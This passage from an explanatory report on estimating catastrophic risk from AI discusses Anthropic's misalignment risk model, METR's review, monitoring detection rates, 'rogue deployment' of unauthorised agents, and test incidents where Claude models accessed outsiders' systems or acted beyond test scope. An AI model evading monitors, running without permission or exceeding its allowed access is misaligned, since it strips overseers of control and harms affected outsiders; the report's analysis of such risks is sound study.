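The last column uses the same logarithmic measure as SaferAI's comparison of terms. Most of the disagreement concerns whether people would stop dangerous systems in time. Carlsmith thought that a frightening but limited disaster could prompt bans and international agreements. Soares expected society not to act on such a warning, and thought an AI able to do $1 trillion in damage would probably be able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic to the last point and considered raising his fifth premise. Doubling it from 40% to 80%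 would raise his original total to about 10%.

Soares recommends writing a chain of conditions for survival as well as one for catastrophe. In his illustration, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive even if one or more of these conditions failed. If they did so in 30% of those cases, the total chance of survival would be 46%.

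Writing both chains is still good practice. Each chain leaves out some routes to its outcome, so if the probabilities in both are right, the true risk lies between the catastrophe chain's result and the survival chain's. A wide gap between the two means the answer depends heavily on which outcome the analyst modeled as requiring every step.

### How developers assess the risk now

SaferAI's researchers are taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control than to cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) falls somewhere between a written argument and a numerical model. It concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In its threat model, an AI with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making later catastrophe more likely.

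The online commentary *making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the structure of Anthropic's model. Anthropic lists eight pathways, including interference with safety research, unauthorised operation inside the company and interference with government decisions. It divides misalignment into three types and rates the terms for each in words. Pervasive misalignment would affect behaviour across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment would appear only with specific ones.

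| Type of misalignment | Chance it is present | Expected harm | Chance that mitigation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High; Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low | Low |

This is recognisably a risk model whose terms a critic can challenge one at a time. But multiplying probabilities expressed in words compounds their vagueness. If "low" can mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two low probabilities can be anything from 0.01% to 1%.

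The terms also depend on the same claim, Anthropic's first, which is that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The commentary calls this the most important claim because several later ones rely on taking a lack of evidence of misalignment as evidence that it is absent. If the first claim is wrong, the chance of hidden misalignment and the chance that mitigation fails both rise, so multiplying the separate ratings would understate the risk.

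Anthropic lists this among the assessment's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities or behaviour change suddenly as they grow. Claude, Anthropic's AI, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review. Such a review might catch faulty reasoning, but it can't provide much reassurance about hidden goals in the same family of models.

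Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, with less credit to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

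The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

METR's reviewers thought the risk was low because, in FAIR terms, the threat actor was weak, not because the defences were strong. A more capable model could therefore make the low rating wrong even if every safeguard stayed the same. Anthropic's assessment covers models as of 15 July 2026, before the company released Claude Opus 5, so applying the rating to later models would require checking what they can do.

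### What the test incidents can and can't measure

AI agents have already acted on real computer systems during security tests. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they are some of the few events an analyst can count.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. Claude had been told that the evaluation was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The fourth later turned up in transcripts that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

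Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general releases.

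An analyst might try to turn these into a rate, with very different results:

| Incidents | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | AISI test runs | 1 in 5 |
| 3 | Transcripts in the first search | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 | Transcripts in the wider search | 1 in 120 million |

Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from adding hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from settings where the AI had little chance to affect anything outside. The lowest rate therefore mostly reflects which transcripts were searched. The AISI rate has a clearer denominator, but it applies to one model doing one kind of hacking task with its usual safeguards off. Even for that setting, a rough 95% interval runs from 11% to 35%, if the runs were independent.

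One investigation also counted unauthorised access to outside systems, while the other counted any unsanctioned action with real effects. The four cases of unauthorised access all came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they are closer to one failure of test design than to four separate warnings.

In both groups, people had left the internet connection open, by mistake or by choice, so the AI didn't have to defeat a working barrier. The incidents therefore provide some evidence about how likely an AI is to act once it has access, but very little about whether it could break out of a properly sealed environment. They also don't show that the AI wanted power, since an agent could exceed its instructions because it was trying too hard to finish its task.

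### Narrower scenarios that analysts can quantify

Loss of control is easier to measure when the analyst assesses an event that would come before a catastrophe. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run inside a company without its permission. That scenario has a specific place and period, unlike a catastrophe by 2070.

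| Scenario | What analysts can count | What they must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent acts on real systems outside a security test | Runs with internet access, and incidents among them | Whether behaviour in tests carries over to ordinary use |
| A company's monitoring misses a harmful action by an AI agent | Staged actions, and the share that monitors catch | Whether real actions would resemble the staged ones |
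| An AI agent runs inside a company without permission for a week | Exercises in which people play the AI's part | Whether the AI would try, and whether anyone would find out |
| AI systems cause $1 billion in damage that nobody intended within a year | Smaller incidents and their costs | How quickly damage grows as AI improves |
| AI systems permanently disempower humanity | Nothing directly | Every term |

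The monitoring scenario is probably the easiest to quantify well. If a company stages 200 harmful actions and its monitors catch 180, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 93%. The company can repeat the exercise for every new model and see whether the rate falls.

Using that rate in a larger estimate requires assumptions about how many attempts an AI would make and where. Anthropic argues, in part, that a misaligned AI would probably make several harmful attempts, that many would occur where monitoring could detect them, and that the company would catch at least one and respond. Suppose an AI makes ten attempts, monitoring covers 60% of the company's systems, and it catches half of the attempts on those systems. If the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is about 97%. If all ten occur on the same system, it is about 60%, and if the AI makes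 only one attempt, it is 30%. Staged exercises can measure the coverage and the detection rate, but not the number or location of the attempts an AI would make.

An analyst can avoid some of these questions by assuming the worst about the AI's intentions. Suppose a company runs 100 exercises in which skilled engineers try to keep an unauthorised agent running for a week, and they succeed twice. If an AI no more capable than the engineers made one such attempt, it would succeed about 2% of the time, or 7% at the top of the 95% interval. The risk would be lower if the AI might not try, so the company can use this estimate as an upper bound without knowing what the AI wants, provided the exercises are realistic. The bound no longer holds once the AI is better at the task than the engineers.

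## Estimating events that have never happened

A company can stage a hundred attempts to keep an unauthorised AI agent running, but nobody can run such trials of an engineered epidemic or a permanent loss of control. The only record of those events is the years in which they did not happen. An analyst can learn something from that record, but less than one might expect from its length.

### What a quiet record shows

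If catastrophes of some kind happen at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of *n* years without one is e^(−*rn*). Statisticians commonly take as an upper bound the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, this happens when *rn* = 3, which gives the "rule of three":

95% upper bound after *n* years with no events ≈ 3/*n* a year

Fifty quiet years therefore give an upper bound of 6% a year, but the true rate could be anywhere below that. For a single figure, an analyst can use the Jeffreys estimate, which adds half an event to the count:

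Jeffreys estimate = (number of events + ½) / *n*

The Jeffreys estimate adds half an event to the number observed and divides by the years of observation, so 50 years without an event give a rate of 1% a year. The analyst starts from a standard spread of possible rates, weighted towards low ones, and updates it using the record. The half event comes from this starting assumption, and when the record contains no events, it is the entire count. Laplace's older "rule of succession" starts from a different assumption and gives 1 in 52, or 1.9%. The 90% range around the Jeffreys estimate runs from 0.004% to 3.8%, so the 1% figure is very uncertain.

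In Righetti's model, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker is 0.15% without AI and about 1% with it. Fifty years without such an epidemic can't settle which rate is right, because the chance of that happening is 93% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one. An analyst who initially thought the two rates equally likely would then be only 61% confident in the lower one. It would take about 350 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

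Rates are harder to estimate for risks that depend on capable AI, because the years before it existed are not evidence of how often catastrophes happen once it does. After three years without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one a year. The method cannot estimate the rate of human extinction, because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinctions in it, whether the rate was high or low.

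### Choosing what to count

The formulas also leave open which years to count. A reference class is the set of past cases that an analyst treats as comparable to the event. Suppose the event is an AI system causing the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Here are three classes an analyst might choose, each with no events:

| Reference class | Quiet years | Jeffreys estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 12.5% |
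| Years since AI research began in the 1950s | 70 | 0.7% |
| Years of recorded history, for any new technology | 5,000 | 0.01% |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The estimate in the top row is high only because the record is so short. The low estimate in the bottom row is valid only if AI resembles the plough and the steam engine in the ways that affect the risk of catastrophe.

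People arguing about AI often choose a reference class without saying so. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested on the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Shendruk's class is failed prophecies, and Hinton's is species living alongside a more intelligent one. The record of prophecies is weak evidence, because people in any surviving civilisation would find that all such prophecies had failed. Hinton's comparison doesn't give a usable rate either, because people design AI systems and test them before release, whereas chickens had no such control over humans.

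The best defense of a reference class is a mechanism it shares with the event being estimated. The two major worms of 2017 are a good class for future worms because future worms would need the same kind of exploit. Even with this class, the estimate depends on the starting date. Counting from 2009 gives about 13% a year, while counting from 2018, after both attacks, gives a Jeffreys estimate of 6%. An honest analyst calculates the rate for several defensible classes and reports the range.

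Even catastrophes that nobody has thought of could have a reference class. In *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, an exercise by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), one forecaster suggested counting how many past catastrophes would have surprised people at the time. That count would help an analyst judge how much to add to a risk estimate for scenarios missing from the list.

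### Counting near misses

Precursor analysis starts from smaller or incomplete versions of the event, which are more common:

Rate of catastrophe = rate of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

Suppose a regulator records 12 cases in six years in which AI agents got into outsiders' computer systems without permission. That is two a year, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 3.5. If one such case in 500 would grow into a $1 billion loss, the rate of those losses is 0.4% a year. But experts might think the true fraction could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, which would put the rate anywhere from 0.04% to 4% a year.

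The method concentrates the uncertainty in one term. The analyst can sometimes reduce that uncertainty by splitting the term into a separate probability for each barrier. If staff noticed nine of the 12 intrusions within an hour, the regulator has a rough success rate for the first barrier, but it still has no data on barriers that no intrusion has reached.

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes a similar case for forecasting smaller losses, because people can observe them and may learn something from them about larger ones. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026. The panel's median forecasts were a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and a 2% chance that by then an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity.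 Dividing 2% by 62% implies that if the smaller event happens, the larger one has about a 3% chance of happening too. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

Observers could begin checking the forecast for the smaller disaster quite soon. The experts estimated that, if it ever happens, there is a one-in-four chance it will happen by 2031, which puts the overall chance by then at about 16%. The implications of such a disaster for the larger risk are less clear. Some forecasters on the panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a far worse catastrophe could occur, so more warning events might eventually lower the larger risk.

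### When the analysis itself is wrong

Suppose a careful report concludes that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers shouldn't simply adopt that figure, because it is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader also has to allow for a flaw:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

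If the argument has a 1% chance of being seriously flawed, and a catastrophe would have a one-in-a-thousand chance in that case, the total is:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw. If another year of refining the model lowered the report's figure to one in ten million, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million, so it would be better to have someone look for mistakes.

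Allowing for error in the argument matters most when the claimed probability is tiny. The same allowance lowers a claimed 10% only to 9.9%. A claim that something is impossible also needs the allowance, because it means only that the probability is zero if the argument is sound.

A 1% estimate for the chance of a flaw is often optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric. Many errors are harmless, like the one in the worm report's cost of replacing computers, so these rates overstate the chance of an error that overturns a conclusion.

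An argument can also fail because its background theory or its model of the particular case is inadequate. Ord and colleagues therefore multiply three probabilities:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

In an AI risk estimate, the theory might be that attackers weigh gain against effort and risk, and the model might be a particular pathway. Suppose the three probabilities are 90%, 70% and 95%. The argument then has about a 60% chance of being sound. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000 if the argument is sound and one in 1,000 if it is flawed. The overall chance is then about one in 2,500, or 40 times the claimed risk.

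An error in a very low estimate is more likely to have made it too low than too high, because almost any alternative is higher. Likewise, allowing for error should lower a very high estimate. Someone who derives a 95% chance of catastrophe from an argument with a 30% chance of being flawed, and who would believe 5% without that argument, should believe 68%.

A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. In the one-in-a-million example, if two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%, and the total probability falls to about 1.1 in a million. Two safety arguments that rely on the same tests of the same AI system wouldn't be independent.

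### When the average loss misleads

Even if the analyst knew how often losses occurred, the largest might be so much bigger than the rest that they determined the average. A distribution with this property has a heavy tail. A common example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is:

P(loss > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^α

Here *m* is the smallest loss counted, and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. These are the results when *m* is $1 million:

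| α | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of the mean from the worst 1% of events | Share from the worst 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 22% | 5% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 66% | 43% |
| 1 | $2 million | Infinite | – | – |

The medians barely differ, so ordinary losses look much the same in every row. Suppose α is 1.1 and an analyst has records of 100 losses. There is a 99% chance that none of them is among the worst 1 in 10,000 losses, which account for 43% of the mean. The average of the recorded losses will therefore usually be below the true mean.

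When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses never converges, however many the analyst collects. Real losses have a maximum, but the mean may then depend mostly on the maximum the analyst assumes. With α at 0.5, half of all losses are below $4 million, but the mean is about $2 billion if the largest possible loss is $1 trillion and about $20 billion if it is $100 trillion.

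Which defence is better can also depend on the tail. Suppose one defence halves every loss and another caps each loss at $1 billion. The cap reduces the expected loss by only 2% if α is 1.5, but by 46% if α is 1.1, which is nearly as much as halving every loss. An analyst couldn't reliably determine the right value of α from twenty past losses, and there are only two for catastrophic worms.

For these reasons an analyst should report a loss exceedance curve alongside the expected loss.

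In the extreme case, extinction, the loss might include all human life until the sun burns out, as Benthall (2026) observes in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. Even an absurdly small probability, multiplied by a loss that large, could justify any precaution. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This reply works only if those probabilities are at least somewhat credible.

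### How far forecasters disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, while Shendruk reports a median of 4.75% among general experts on existential risk.

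Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for epidemics and nuclear war too, which suggests that their answers reflected their general outlook as well as evidence about each threat.

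The wording of such questions can greatly change the answers. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were roughly a million times lower. One of its employees thought the effect would be weaker among tournament participants. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be as large as many of the disagreements between groups.

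The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a newer panel about catastrophes caused by AI and has begun collecting forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* in September, which takes the median of four leading models' forecasts. Both the panel survey and the Outlook define a catastrophe as the death of more than about a tenth of humanity.

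| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, mid-2026 | 0.3% | 2% |
| Experts, assuming slow AI progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Experts, assuming rapid AI progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% |

The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The forecast risk was very uneven over time, with only 0.01% in the first 12 months, leaving an average of about 0.14% a year for the rest of the period to 2030. A year without such an event in 2027 would therefore be almost no evidence against the forecast.

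Many people who work on AI give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 25%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction.

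Hubinger's figure is about 1% a year, while the expert panel's 0.3% by 2030, for a less extreme event, is about 0.07% a year. The periods are easy to confuse, as when Shendruk restated Hubinger's "next decade" as "by 2030", which would more than double the yearly rate.

Different definitions explain some of the other gaps. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. This is far higher than the panel's 0.3%, partly because the MIT survey counted $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of privacy or democratic norms, as a catastrophe. It also reported means, which a few high answers can raise, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported medians.

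The choice of averaging method also matters in small groups. Three Samotsvety forecasters gave 0.8%, 2% and 10% for an accidental biological or chemical catastrophe. The group used a geometric mean to get 2.6%, whereas the ordinary mean is 4.3%.

### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Forecasting accuracy so far gives little reason to trust one of these groups over the other. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the medians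 were more accurate than extending past trends.

Nearly everyone has underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that leading human and AI forecasters had that summer put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5%.

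These misses aren't independent. Todd attributes many of his own to doubt in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, and getting that wrong would make a whole set of forecasts too slow. But most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on economic output and employment by now, so people who underestimate what AI can do don't necessarily underestimate the harm it will cause.

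The panel's conditional forecasts show roughly how much the error matters. An expert who considered rapid progress 25% likely and slow progress 75% likely, ignoring anything in between, would put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.31%. Reversing those weights raises it to 0.77%. Correcting for speed could therefore more than double the panel's estimate, but it would still be far from Hubinger's. Most of that disagreement must concern what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, as it did between Carlsmith and Soares.

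AI forecasters have improved quickly. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, notes that the human baseline dates from 2024. A more serious limitation for risk analysis is that nearly every term in a pathway is conditional. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it about a year earlier, and that specialists thought it was still behind the best superforecasters. Good results on questions that resolve within months are also weak evidence of how well AI can forecast events in 2050.

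### Are the numbers meaningless?

Shendruk calls an individual's probability of doom "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many hunches produces only another hunch. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of extinction have no knowledge, evidence or models that make their guesses more credible than anyone else's. Weather forecasters have physics and long records, but nothing equivalent exists for extinction by AI. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

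Benthall objects that the claims don't specify the hazard or how it would reach its victims. If the fear is an engineered virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and biologists are best placed to judge whether it is feasible. AI might only speed up an invention that would have happened anyway, in which case public health deserves at least as much attention as AI. This criticism is strong against a bare "10%", which gives an analyst no component estimates to examine, but much weaker against a model that estimates the risk with and without AI.

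Harford adds that people make predictions for many reasons besides informing a decision, including attention and reputation. Even an accurate forecast may not lead to a good decision. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops, so even a correct total would have led the company to build the wrong machines.

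*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends rough probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers gave warnings without large statistical trials to support them. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they must rely on imprecise and disputed judgements because they have nothing else. This argument shows that decision-makers need some judgement of likelihood, but not that a particular expert's judgement is good.

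The critics are right that most published figures for extinction risk measure opinion, but a decision-maker who refuses to give a number still makes a judgement about the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion a year and would remove a thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe that killed 800 million people. If each life is valued at $5 million, the safeguard is worth its price when the chance of that catastrophe exceeds 0.25% a year. A government that rejects the safeguard on cost grounds is acting as though the chance is lower.

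Writing the figure down also shows which disagreements matter. Hubinger's 1% a year would justify the safeguard, while the expert panel's 0.07% and the AI models' average of 0.11% would not, so the government would have to examine why the estimates differ. If the safeguard cost $200 million instead, the break-even chance would be 0.005% a year. Every forecast in the table is above that, so the government could go ahead without settling the dispute.

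## When attackers, defenders and AI systems change

The calculation for the $10 billion safeguard assumed that it would remove a thousandth of the risk, however anyone responded. But attackers can notice a new defence and go elsewhere. An analyst will miss this if they lower susceptibility to reflect the defence but leave the number of attempts unchanged.

### Defending the riskier target

Suppose a criminal gang makes ten attempts a year to shut down two water utilities, North and South, and each success costs $10 million. The gang makes eight of the attempts on North, where 25% succeed, and two on South, where 20% succeed. The expected loss is $20 million a year at North and $4 million at South.

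North looks like the obvious place to spend a limited budget. Spending all of it there would cut North's susceptibility to 5%. Spreading the money would bring both utilities to 15%. These are the total expected losses per year:

| Plan | The gang keeps its present split | Every attempt goes to the easier target |
|---|---|---|
| No new defence | $24 million | $25 million |
| Protect North heavily | $8 million | $20 million |
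| Improve both | $15 million | $15 million |

In a model that holds the number of attempts on each utility fixed, heavily protecting North saves $16 million a year. If the gang moves entirely to South, the saving is only $4 million. Improving both utilities becomes the better plan once five of the eight attempts on North move to South.

When an analyst compares two defences, errors in the terms they share usually cancel, but the effect of displacement, where attackers switch to other targets, does not. Displacement makes a defence that protects only one target less effective and barely affects the other defence, so it can reverse their ranking.

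The result also depends on whose losses the analyst counts. The fixed model predicts that North will still lose $4 million a year after heavy protection, but if the gang leaves, North loses nothing. North's analyst would therefore underestimate the benefit of protection, while a regulator responsible for both utilities would overestimate it. FAIR's probability of action can represent attackers who give up on North, but it doesn't show where they go next.

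Attackers don't always move. A state that wants to disable one particular site has little use for an easier one.

### The dispute over bioterrorism estimates

American risk analysts argued about this problem for years after the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents using an event tree, and experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices as well as for the technical steps.

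In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the US National Research Council advised against using the DHS assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. The council argued that the probability of a terrorist's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists watch the defences and adjust, so an analyst should derive their choices from what they want and what they can see. The council also wanted DHS to remove the part of the model that covered repeated attacks, because a first attack would change every assumption in it.

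Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the formula behind many such assessments. Its three terms roughly match FAIR's threat event frequency, susceptibility and loss magnitude. Cox objected that the terms are ambiguous, that the formula ignores correlations between them, that the resulting risks can't simply be added up, and that ranking targets by risk doesn't show how to divide a budget. The two utilities illustrate the last objection. If every attempt goes to the easier target, cutting susceptibility to 5% at South alone saves nothing, and doing so at North alone saves $5 million. Doing both saves $20 million, which no one could work out by scoring the utilities separately.

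DHS (2008) replied that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered the terrorists' objectives. It also objected that two of the reviewers' alternative models assumed terrorists would know which choices would do the most harm, which even the government couldn't always predict after years of work on such models. DHS said a realistic model would need data on what terrorists believed the consequences would be, and that those data didn't exist.

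DHS also cited a poll of specialists, *Summary of Risk and Decision Analysis Expert Polling* (Ezell and VonWinterfeldt, 2008). DHS said the specialists' views and the literature showed that using experts' probabilities for terrorists' decisions was at best reasonable and at worst debatable. In 2010 Ezell and co-authors, including the DHS manager of the assessment, went further and argued that judging the probability of a terrorist's action was not fundamentally different from judging that of a natural hazard or an engineering failure.

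*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses invented examples to show how attackers' reactions to a risk ranking can affect whether it proves correct. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which seem too hard. The attacker picks the third, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might instead choose whichever attack the defender rated most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would come true.

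*Danger Zone*, a later review of the field, calls this line of criticism tautological because it assumes that attackers know the defender's probabilities. That is a fair reply to the ranking example, but Brown and Cox give another example that holds even if the defender's analysis stays secret.

A terrorist can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either plan kills a million people if it succeeds against an undefended target. The defender can cut the toll from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. Since B is more likely to succeed, a defender using conventional analysis spends the whole budget on defending against B. But if the terrorist can find out in advance whether B will work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

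The terrorist's research also raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, although neither plan has improved. An AI system that helped attackers discard plans that wouldn't work could have the same effect. A test of how well the system helped them carry out each plan wouldn't detect this. Brown and Cox suggest that the risk is lowest when the terrorist can check both plans, because some attacks will then look pointless. The terrorist then makes fewer attempts, but the chance of a successful attack is still 72%.

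Their third example uses records of past attacks, in which type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%. Elite attackers nearly always chose A, so its higher success rate may partly reflect their skill and does not by itself show that A needs the stronger defence.

| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| All, as the defender sees them | 46% | 11% |

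For both groups, attack B is about twice as likely to succeed as attack A. If a stronger defence against A pushed every attacker to B, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. Success rates recorded before capable AI was available may mislead in a similar way, because they partly reflect which attackers had the skill to try which attacks.

Ezell responded that analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. In their rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) said that analysts can't allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They are right on both points, but a counterexample doesn't show how often a formula fails, and Ezell's doubt about the alternatives remains reasonable.

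The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) kept threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to break down a risk, but called their product inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism. Analysts can handle dependence between the terms by making each one conditional on the others. Feedback is harder to handle because a choice that changes one term then changes the others.

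### When success attracts more attackers

Ransomware gangs notice when other gangs get paid. If each successful attack attracts *k* further attempts on average, and a share *s* of attempts succeed, the yearly number of attempts settles at:

Attempts = background attempts ÷ (1 − *k* × *s*)

Background attempts are those that would happen without any imitation. Suppose there are 80 of them a year and each success attracts four more attempts.

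| Chance of success | Attempts per year | Successes | Successes if attempts stayed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 133 | 13 | 10 |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | 20 |

If AI raises an attack's chance of success from 5% to 20%, a model with a fixed number of attempts predicts four times as many successful attacks. A model in which each success leads to four more attempts on average predicts sixteen times as many. At 25%, each attempt leads to one more on average, and the number of attempts grows until something outside the model stops it, such as arrests, better defences or a shortage of victims able to pay.

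Statisticians call models of this kind self-exciting. *Danger Zone* describes their use on terrorist attacks in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, but cites a study of suicide attacks that found no clear copycat effect. Analysts therefore can't assume that every kind of successful attack attracts imitators, and a value of *k* estimated from terrorist attacks may not apply to criminals seeking money.

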